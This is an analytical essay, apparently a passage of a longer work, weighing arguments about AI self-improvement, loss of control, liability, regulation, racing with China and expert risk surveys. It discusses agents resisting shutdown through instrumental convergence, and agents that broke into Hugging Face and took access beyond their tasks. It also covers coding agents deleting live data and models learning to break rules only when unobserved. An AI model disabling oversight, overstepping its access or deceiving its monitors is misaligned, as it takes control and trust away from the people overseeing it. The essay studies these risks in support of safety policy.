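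Recent experience gives these doubts some support. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, and cite several researchers who think agents have so far found only the easiest improvements. Research also needs chips for experiments, and an AI researcher gains little from thinking quickly if it has to wait for them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the rest. Local opposition also led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

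The point about harder ideas is weaker than it looks, because *r* already takes the difficulty into account. Chip makers doubled the density of their chips about 21 times while doubling their research effort about four times, which makes *r* about 5 for that industry. Ideas were becoming harder to find, but a research workforce that grew as fast as chip density would have more than made up for this. Intel could not double its engineers with every generation of chips, but an AI company can run more artificial researchers whenever its software becomes more efficient. Naam's calculation also assumes that each machine designs its successor from scratch, whereas developers build on the model they already have.

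The chess example depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so if a program's rating rises at a constant rate, its odds of winning grow exponentially.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Bottlenecks may well be keeping the loop from sustaining itself today, and they could do so for years. But they protect people only if they stop progress before AI systems become dangerous, and nobody has given a reason to expect chips, data or electricity to run short by then.

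### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong starting point for human-level intelligence. A young child learns from watching and touching things that a cup will fall if she pushes it off a table, and she can use that knowledge to plan. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text does not acquire this kind of working model of the world, and that more text and chips will not supply it. If he is right, faster research on language models would improve them, but human-level intelligence would require a different invention.

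One of LeCun's supporting arguments is out of date. He used to argue that a language model's errors compound. If each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 10,000 words has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of staying right. This calculation holds only if the model never notices and repairs a mistake. Agents now run their own code, read the error messages and try again, and they can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person hours.

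Ord's broader doubt, still unresolved, is that even unlimited computing power might not produce skill where no clear scoring rule exists. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a computer can score, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues similarly consider a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, in the near term, in fields where work is easily checked than across intellectual work as a whole.

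But a system can be dangerous without a child's understanding of the world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on language models, and skill at breaking into computers is easy to check because each attempt either works or fails. LeCun himself expects other designs to reach human-level intelligence eventually. Agents that are good at programming and running experiments could help people find those designs sooner, even if no language model reaches that level by itself.

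### Why a machine might resist the off switch

Turing did not explain why machines would act against the people who built them. Later writers gave a reason that does not assume that machines fear death or enjoy power. Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a financial report by Friday, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before then. The agent has an 80 per cent chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone, and a 99 per cent chance if it disables the switch, which carries a 1 per cent risk of some other failure.

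The comparison has the same result whether the goal is to prove a theorem or to sell bottles. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself would also help the agent with nearly any of these goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, an agent can switch off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of 99 others. If the agent's goal is equally likely to be any ranking of these 100 outcomes, the best plan begins with staying on for 99 per cent of possible goals, because being off ranks first in only 1 per cent.

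Thorstad examined such results in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) and concluded that they support much weaker claims than people draw from them. Showing that some power is useful for most goals does not show that an AI system would probably pursue its goals so far that it disempowered humanity. For example, an agent can keep itself running for a few more days without taking control of anything else.

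The theorem also counts possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of a pile of steel are bridges, but engineers still build bridges. A trained model may not even have a fixed goal and seek the best possible plan for achieving it. It may have a mixture of habits, some learned from human writing, that leads it to work hard on one task and stop readily when asked.

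Some goals give an agent a reason to leave its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of having a value of 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of having a value of -10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 2, while letting her stop the action whenever it would be harmful has an expected value of 6. The machine does better by deferring to her, as long as it remains uncertain and she usually knows what is good for her. Developers do not yet know how to train that attitude reliably into a large neural network.

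Thorstad's criticism refutes the claim that mathematics makes power-seeking inevitable, but it does not show that power-seeking is unlikely in the systems that companies are building. Those companies train agents to get past obstacles in long tasks, and extra permissions or computers remove many obstacles. The agents in the July 2026 break-ins gained access to systems outside their tasks without being told to acquire power. Nobody yet knows whether a more capable agent would resist people trying to stop it, and premise 1 implies that its developers could not promise that it wouldn't.

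### Errors that nobody can learn from

People have usually made dangerous machines safer by learning from accidents. After an aeroplane crashes, investigators work out what failed and manufacturers change the next design. People die in these accidents, but the method works as long as enough people remain alive and in charge to apply the lesson. After the Titan submersible imploded, the Coast Guard published its findings and recommended new rules. If people lost control of an advanced AI system, the system might obstruct their attempts to repair it.

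An agent that had copied itself to computers around the world would survive the closure of any one data centre. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that machines able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people as well as outperform them. They also warn that a country afraid of falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. One misjudgement could then start a war, even if the AI was not seeking power. Several governments have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

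Fast progress makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If a company releases ten models, each slightly stronger than the one before, a fault in the third does limited damage and people can correct it before the tenth. Ord warns that self-improvement could replace those small steps with a few large jumps, leaving no systems of intermediate power to learn from. He adds that a single misaligned model doing AI research could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A leader's advantage over rivals a few months behind could also, he says, grow until no competitor could restrain it.

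Tests on weaker models may also falsely reassure developers. Suppose that a weak model tries to get around its controls, and its developers catch it and train it until it stops. The training will look successful whether the model has learned not to break the rules or only not to break them when it is likely to get caught. The developers might not discover the difference until they have a model strong enough to get away with breaking the rules.

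The four years since ChatGPT's release have passed without an irreversible disaster, which is weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the chance of such a disaster were 20 per cent a year, four years would pass without one about 41 per cent of the time. A much smaller risk of 0.5 per cent a year, if nobody reduces it, adds up to about 22 per cent over fifty years.

An argument from irreversibility can count against almost any new technology, even a safe one, because someone can imagine it causing a final disaster. Critics once warned that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists could reply that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment, because the world has never contained machines more capable than people. They have to rely on the three links, and the evidence for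 each is incomplete.

Some specialists have become more worried as that evidence has come in. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September 2026, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on reducing that risk.

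### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a sudden and final loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what a model can do in a test and what organisations use it for. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where a mistake could kill someone, which would give people time to notice and correct faults.

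The economy so far looks much as they predicted. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Anthropic expects far faster change, but agrees that even with greater intelligence, learning what a drug does over decades of use would take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence automatically brings power. A system can do only what its access allows, and engineers have long experience of limiting access. They can give a program the fewest permissions it needs, watch for unusual behaviour, and install automatic cut-offs that work independently of the program. Organisations also try new tools on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. A machine that followed orders so literally that the result was disastrous, as in Wiener's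 bottle factory, would fail those early trials and never be put in charge of anything important.

Several ordinary defences can be very strong together. If five independent safeguards each stopped 90 per cent of dangerous failures, only 1 in 100,000 would get past all five. A catastrophe would then require a long chain of unlikely events, and people could improve each safeguard without first solving the alignment problem.

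The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause disabled all five on 1 per cent of occasions, about 1 failure in 100 would get through, a thousand times as many as calculated. For example, a manager in a hurry could approve broad access and switch off the monitoring at the same time, or an agent skilled at breaking into computers could attack several safeguards at once. People had reportedly switched off some of the guardrails before the break-ins of July 2026.

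Organisations have also trusted agents sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. PocketOS and Amazon both let agents change live systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that firms learn from this kind of loss, as Replit did, but firms can only learn from accidents they survive.

Their evidence about slow adoption comes mostly from hospitals, factories and offices, but the feedback loop runs inside AI companies, where adoption has been very fast. At Anthropic, Claude's share of new code rose from the low single digits to more than 80 per cent in about 15 months. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can reach the internet while such a company is still testing it, before any hospital has bought it.

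AI does help defenders. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to protect important software. People then had to fix them, which took longer than finding them. An attacker with a similar model needs to find only one that nobody has fixed yet.

Slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect automated research to compress decades of progress into years or months, and they hope for medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. A new medicine has to pass clinical trials and win a regulator's approval before it helps anyone, but an AI agent can break into a computer network without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be much stronger if AI companies handled their unreleased models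 as cautiously as a hospital handles an untested drug.

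## Would outside rules make builders and users safer?

Hospitals handle untested drugs carefully partly because the law requires it and partly because injured patients can sue. Governments can likewise set rules for AI companies in advance, or let each company choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm. Premise 5 is that binding rules from outside would reduce the risk by enough to justify their cost. If the threat of lawsuits already made companies careful enough, new rules would add expense without making anyone safer, so the case for rules depends on where that threat fails to make companies careful enough.

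### Paying for harm afterwards

Strict liability, the rule at issue in the ChatGPT cases, gives a company a reason to take any precaution that is worth its cost. Suppose a developer could prevent $3 million of expected harm a year by spending $1 million on better tests. It would buy the tests to save money, and no official would need to know about them. If the tests cost $5 million, it would skip them and pay the damages, which is also cheaper for society. The expected damages also raise the product's price, so people use a dangerous product less.

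Under the other main rule, negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Courts can judge this fairly well for a lorry driver, but they have few settled practices against which to judge a maker of advanced AI. A company that meets the standard also pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so its prices stay too low and it sells too much.

Customers can sometimes pressure a company to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. If they know that one coding agent deletes more databases than another, they will pay less for it. But customers often misjudge such risks, and people who aren't customers can't apply this pressure when the agent damages their computers.

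In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that help decide between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need regulation.

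One argument for leaving AI companies to decide for themselves is that they know their models, training data and test results far better than any official does. A badly informed regulator may demand an expensive test that finds nothing. But the companies' advantage is smaller than a drug or car maker's, because they cannot predict how their own models will behave in new situations. Governments also know things that developers don't, such as which foreign hackers are trying to steal models. And a regulator that receives incident reports from every company may notice a pattern that no single company would see.

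Companies' limited ability to pay, by contrast, is a reason for outside rules, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $500 million, one-twentieth of that. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined such cases, in which the party at fault cannot pay all it owes.

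Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and would halve the chance of the accident. It would save the world $5 billion a year but the firm only $250 million, so the firm won't buy it. A regulator could do good by requiring it, even without being sure that it works. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it works and otherwise it does nothing, the expected saving is $3 billion a year, still more than the cost. Below a 40 per cent chance, the rule would cost more than it saved. The same is true if the yearly chance of the accident is really 0.1 per cent, because even a rule that was certain to work would then save only $500 million a year. Premise 5 therefore depends on how large the danger is, as well as on how good the regulators are.

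A company's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. When an agent wipes a customer's files, the customer knows whom to sue. The families in the ChatGPT cases could also identify the defendant, but they have to prove that a conversation contributed to a death. If criminals used a model to write a computer worm, victims in many countries might never learn which model it was. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no functioning courts in which to sue.

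Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to examine careful companies as well as careless ones. This difference matters less for advanced AI, since only a handful of companies need inspecting. Delays to useful products would be a bigger drawback than the expense of inspection.

Liability therefore works reasonably well when an AI product injures a few customers of a rich company, but badly when the product could cause a catastrophe. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally does more good than using one. Regulators can set rules to address harm that companies could never pay for, and people can still sue over faults the regulators did not foresee.

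Rules may even encourage useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make mistakes, and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits can keep firms from entering a market or trying something new. A company can invest with more confidence if it knows that meeting a published safety standard will reduce or remove its liability. But if the standard is weak, it would also protect the company from claims by people it injures.

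### Could larger damages and insurance close the gap?

Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed ways to make liability work for disasters too large to compensate. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he suggested that when a company's AI causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, so that the company pays while it still has the money.

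The idea is hard to apply to the $50 billion firm, which would not pay for $9.5 billion of its $10 billion of expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness also causes a $100 million accident once every five years on average. To make up the difference, a court would have to add $47.5 billion to the damages for each accident, nearly the whole value of the firm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages. Punitive damages of nine times would add $900 million per accident, or $180 million a year on average, and the firm would still bear only about 7 per cent of the risk.

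The proposal works better if warning accidents are frequent, and a legislature could make it easier for courts to use. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and regulation is hard because it requires the same estimate.

Weil also proposed requiring developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. An insurer that could lose billions has a reason to inspect developers and can charge careless ones more. The United States has done something similar with nuclear power since 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a large accident they all pay into a shared fund, which can provide more than $16 billion. The law limits what they owe beyond that, and the government still licenses and inspects every reactor.

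Some insurers have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. In 2025, however, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover businesses against costly mistakes by their chatbots, through a start-up called Armilla.

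Insurers can handle many separate accidents, but they struggle when one cause produces them all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all 10,000 firms use the same model and one fault hits them together once a century, the average yearly cost is the same, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. No private insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar accident. The broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024.

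Compulsory insurance could still make companies more careful about accidents costing up to a few billion dollars, including many that AI agents might cause. For much larger accidents, liability leaves most of the risk with the public, so outside rules matter more.

### Large companies and central control

Some critics fear that rules would protect the largest AI companies from competition. A $5 million audit would take 0.025 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to shape the rules. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported in November 2026 that Yann LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. When Meta published a model in 2024 that anyone could download,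 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

Meta stood to gain from this position, since free models weaken rivals that charge for theirs. But regulators have protected established firms in the past. The US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline routes and fares for forty years and did not let a single new company join the major airlines.

That board decided who could compete, whereas a safety test applies to whatever a company builds. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from most duties, as California does. For a company just over California's $500 million revenue line, the $5 million audit would cost at most 1 per cent of revenue. Lawsuits and compulsory insurance also favour rich companies, and they don't exempt small firms unless someone adds an exemption.

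Outside rules are harder to apply to open models. Once a developer publishes a model, people copy it, and nobody can recall or shut down every copy. A law that required developers to keep a working off switch would in effect ban them from publishing the models it covered. LeCun and Zuckerberg could fairly call this a loss of freedom and competition. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the model, because the copying that makes publication valuable also makes a dangerous release permanent.

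Leaving AI unregulated would not necessarily spread control more widely. Very few companies can afford to train advanced models, and if AI research begins to speed itself up, the leading company could extend its lead. The White House already influences who may use new models, and no statute limits that power. A law could restrict officials as well as companies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block a model only for specified dangers, with protection against political favouritism.

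### Rules that aim at the wrong danger

Amodei also writes that his company, Anthropic, did not ask for such powers earlier because in 2023 and 2024 it expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then, he argues, could easily have created useless paperwork and missed the real problem. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety plans and incidents, so that lawmakers could later write better-aimed rules. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to require tests by outsiders, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse.

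A sensible rule can go out of date. For example, current laws use computing thresholds to decide which models they cover. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a model that just meets the threshold two years later with about a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. Regulators could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more models that are harmless by the standards of the day.

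Waiting to regulate AI is also risky because of the Collingridge dilemma: people can change a technology most easily when it is new, but by the time they understand its effects, it may be too widespread to control. Amodei complains that AI can go from a toy to something extremely powerful in the years that Congress takes to pass a law. He runs Anthropic, which would have to comply with the rules, but that doesn't guarantee good judgement, since Anthropic could probably pass the tests he proposes more easily than a smaller rival.

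The objection is therefore strongest against detailed rules that are hard to change. A duty to report incidents should remain useful as the technology changes, and it gives officials information they lack. A law can also specify a required result, such as protecting models from theft, and let an agency update the methods. But that gives the agency more power, which brings back the problem of capture.

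### The race with China

The Trump administration argues that rules could make the United States lose its lead in AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, it has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers", and the president has written that whoever wins AI wins. An American law cannot bind a laboratory in Beijing. If it slows only the more careful country, the world may end up with more dangerous systems, and the United States may have to live with systems built by a rival.

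An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose that American developers are certain to build a very powerful system first, with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and that a few months of extra testing would reduce this to 5 per cent. The delay might let a rival finish first, with a system that carries a 20 per cent chance. The extra testing lowers the overall risk as long as it gives the rival less than a one-in-three chance of winning. At one in three, the weighted average of the two risks is back at 10 per cent. Someone who also fears living under the rival's power would accept only a smaller chance. The objection therefore depends on how much a particular rule would slow American companies.

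Many rules would slow AI developers very little. Reporting a break-in takes a few days of staff time. Protecting models from theft takes longer, but it helps to preserve a lead, since a country that can steal an American model does not need to develop a better one first. A long pause by the United States alone could lose that lead, particularly if it is only a few months.

Rendall and colleagues reply that racing is more dangerous than the administration assumes. The United States might lose. The race might also start a war, both because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage and because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Or the winner might lose control of its own system, in which case no country would gain from winning. Even a government that cares only about its own power therefore has a reason to slow down.

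Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all. They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States are responsible for nearly all the talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The American government has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could provoke a real one.

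This is the weaker part of their case. They can judge China mainly by its public statements and actions, which would look much the same if it had a secret programme. China could also change course within months if its leaders came to believe what American officials say about AI. But the same uncertainty weakens the case made by the administration, which treats the race as a fact.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument for speed. In 2024 he recommended that the United States build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that he did not explain how the United States would get China to accept this without a war, and that the current administration has shown little interest in alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. But Aschenbrenner's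 plan needs somebody to decide when to use the lead for safety, and companies that fear each other as well as China are unlikely to do so without a rule.

Countries could cooperate before agreeing on a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because it did not want its enemy's weapons to go off by accident. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment research for the same reason. They accept that a ban on dangerous systems would be harder to enforce, especially once better software lets people build them on ordinary hardware.

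### How many lives would a delay cost?

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, people it could have saved will die during every month that rules delay it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the risk of human extinction a subject of academic study, develops this objection in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

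About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population, which the United Nations put at 8.2 billion in 2024. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths. The delay would save as many lives, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points.

By this measure, a developer who thinks the total risk is below 0.75 per cent should never wait a year. If the risk is 10 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if safety work in that time removes about a thirteenth of the risk, or 0.75 percentage points. A 90-day review would have to remove only 0.19 points. If AI would prevent just one death in ten, a full year's wait would have to remove only about 0.08 points. A rule causes deaths in this way only if it delays the particular systems that would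 prevent them.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths, which makes the case for speed look stronger. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would let them live about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would give people more years on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. At that level, a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years, the same as they have left now.

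The real choice is about when to launch, and here his model recommends more caution. Let *m*₀ be the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, *m*₁ the share who die each year after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should wait until the chance of disaster has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

At that point, another day of waiting costs as much through ordinary deaths as it gains through safety. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent and *m*₁ at 0.07 per cent. If safety work halves the risk every year, *r* is 0.69 and the launch should wait until the risk is about 3.4 per cent. His formula gives these waiting times:

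| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting often gains too little when safety work is very slow, and the wait is short when safety work is very fast. So even in a model designed to account for the harms of delay, the best choice is to wait months or years if the starting risk is substantial.

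The waits are probably too short for the present population. Bostrom gets his yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life, but the actual rate is about 0.75 per cent because much of the world is young. Using that rate raises the wait in the middle of the table from 2.6 years to about 4.4. The correction would be smaller for much longer waits, since today's young people would grow old.

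Bostrom's more detailed models support moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full release. He argues that researchers learn most when they can test the real system. A rule requiring thorough testing just before release would fit this advice quite well. He thinks such a rule might in theory be better than a ban, but that officials would struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

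Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Companies might move their work to less careful countries. A pause that exempted national security could shift AI into military hands. If chips and software kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden, and people would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. A pause called too early might also persuade the public that the warnings were false. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they count against premise 5 if the rule is a general halt.

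His calculations leave out anyone not yet born. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that people would have to consider other important factors to decide which timing was best overall. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a few years' delay would not, and he concluded in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if those generations count. The simple count of deaths also gives the same weight to a child who dies in a catastrophe as to an old person who dies during a delay, although the child would normally lose many more years of life.

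The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper says nothing about consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that most people would refuse a sizeable risk of dying soon in return for a chance of living a thousand years, and that companies should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that risk. At present a few companies make the decision for everyone. A vote would give it to the healthy majority, although Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

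### What aviation's record can show

Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Few industries have better safety records or data. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times safer.

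Rules did not produce all of this improvement. Engines and weather forecasts also got better, and airlines know that a crash drives customers away. The effect of rules is easier to see in a single case. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Manufacturers already sold a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, but many airliners did not carry it. The FAA then required it on large airliners, and crashes of this kind became much rarer in the United States. Some airlines would have installed the device anyway, so the rule explains only part of the decline, but it made airlines that would have waited install it too.

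Airlines also offer some evidence that competition doesn't have to make companies careless if none of them can gain an advantage by skipping basic precautions. When Congress began to remove controls on fares and routes in 1978, it left the safety rules in place. New airlines entered and competed hard on price, and flying continued to become safer.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how government certification can fail. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and did not fully understand the flight-control software that pushed the nose down in both crashes. An AI auditor chosen and paid by the developer could have the same weakness. But after the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months while Boeing corrected the design. No American agency has a comparable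 statutory power to withdraw an advanced AI model.

The parts of aviation safety that deal with accidents after they happen would transfer to AI most easily. Companies could report failures to an independent body, which would investigate them and tell everyone what to fix. This should help with agents that delete data or break into computers, because people can survive those failures and learn from them. It would also protect chatbot users better than waiting for a family to sue.

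Certification would transfer less well from aviation to AI. Engineers understand why a wing bends, and they can load it in a test until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable theory, and their tests are less reliable. AI companies also replace their models every few months, while a new airliner takes years to design. Certifiers could still reject a model that plainly failed, such as one that broke into other computers during testing, but passing would be much weaker evidence of safety than it is for an aircraft.

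Amodei limits the comparison to today's AI. If the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he thinks governments may need stricter measures than the tests he now proposes.

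## What experts believe, and how much their estimates show

Some calculations about regulation depend on how likely a catastrophe is. A $2 billion precaution is worth buying if a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar accident, but a waste of money if the chance is 0.1 per cent. No records exist from which to calculate this chance, so the figures people quote come from asking experts.

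### Four surveys

Müller and Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting politics and economics. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024. Saeri and colleagues questioned specialists in AI risk in late 2025.

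| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, mostly AI researchers | Human-level AI turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity | About 1 in 3 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median of 3% among subject experts, 0.38% among superforecasters |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
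| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | One kind of AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated of 24 risks |

AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate had been 5 per cent a year earlier. When the group combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

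The tournament produced even more disagreement. Seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. The others' estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers. The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, who also disagree about questions much closer to their work. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30 per cent chance.

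Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because a researcher could favour either step whether she put the risk at 2 per cent or at 50.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

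Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries and estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to late 2030.

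They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent and concentration of power at 18 per cent. Competition between developers, the race to the bottom described in premise 3, was at 16.6 per cent.

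In the other scenario, companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The figures then fell to 7 per cent for competition and 9 per cent for misalignment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

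The figures for the eighteen risks of at least 10 per cent cannot simply be added up to show that disaster is nearly certain. If each risk were exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent if all the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably linked.

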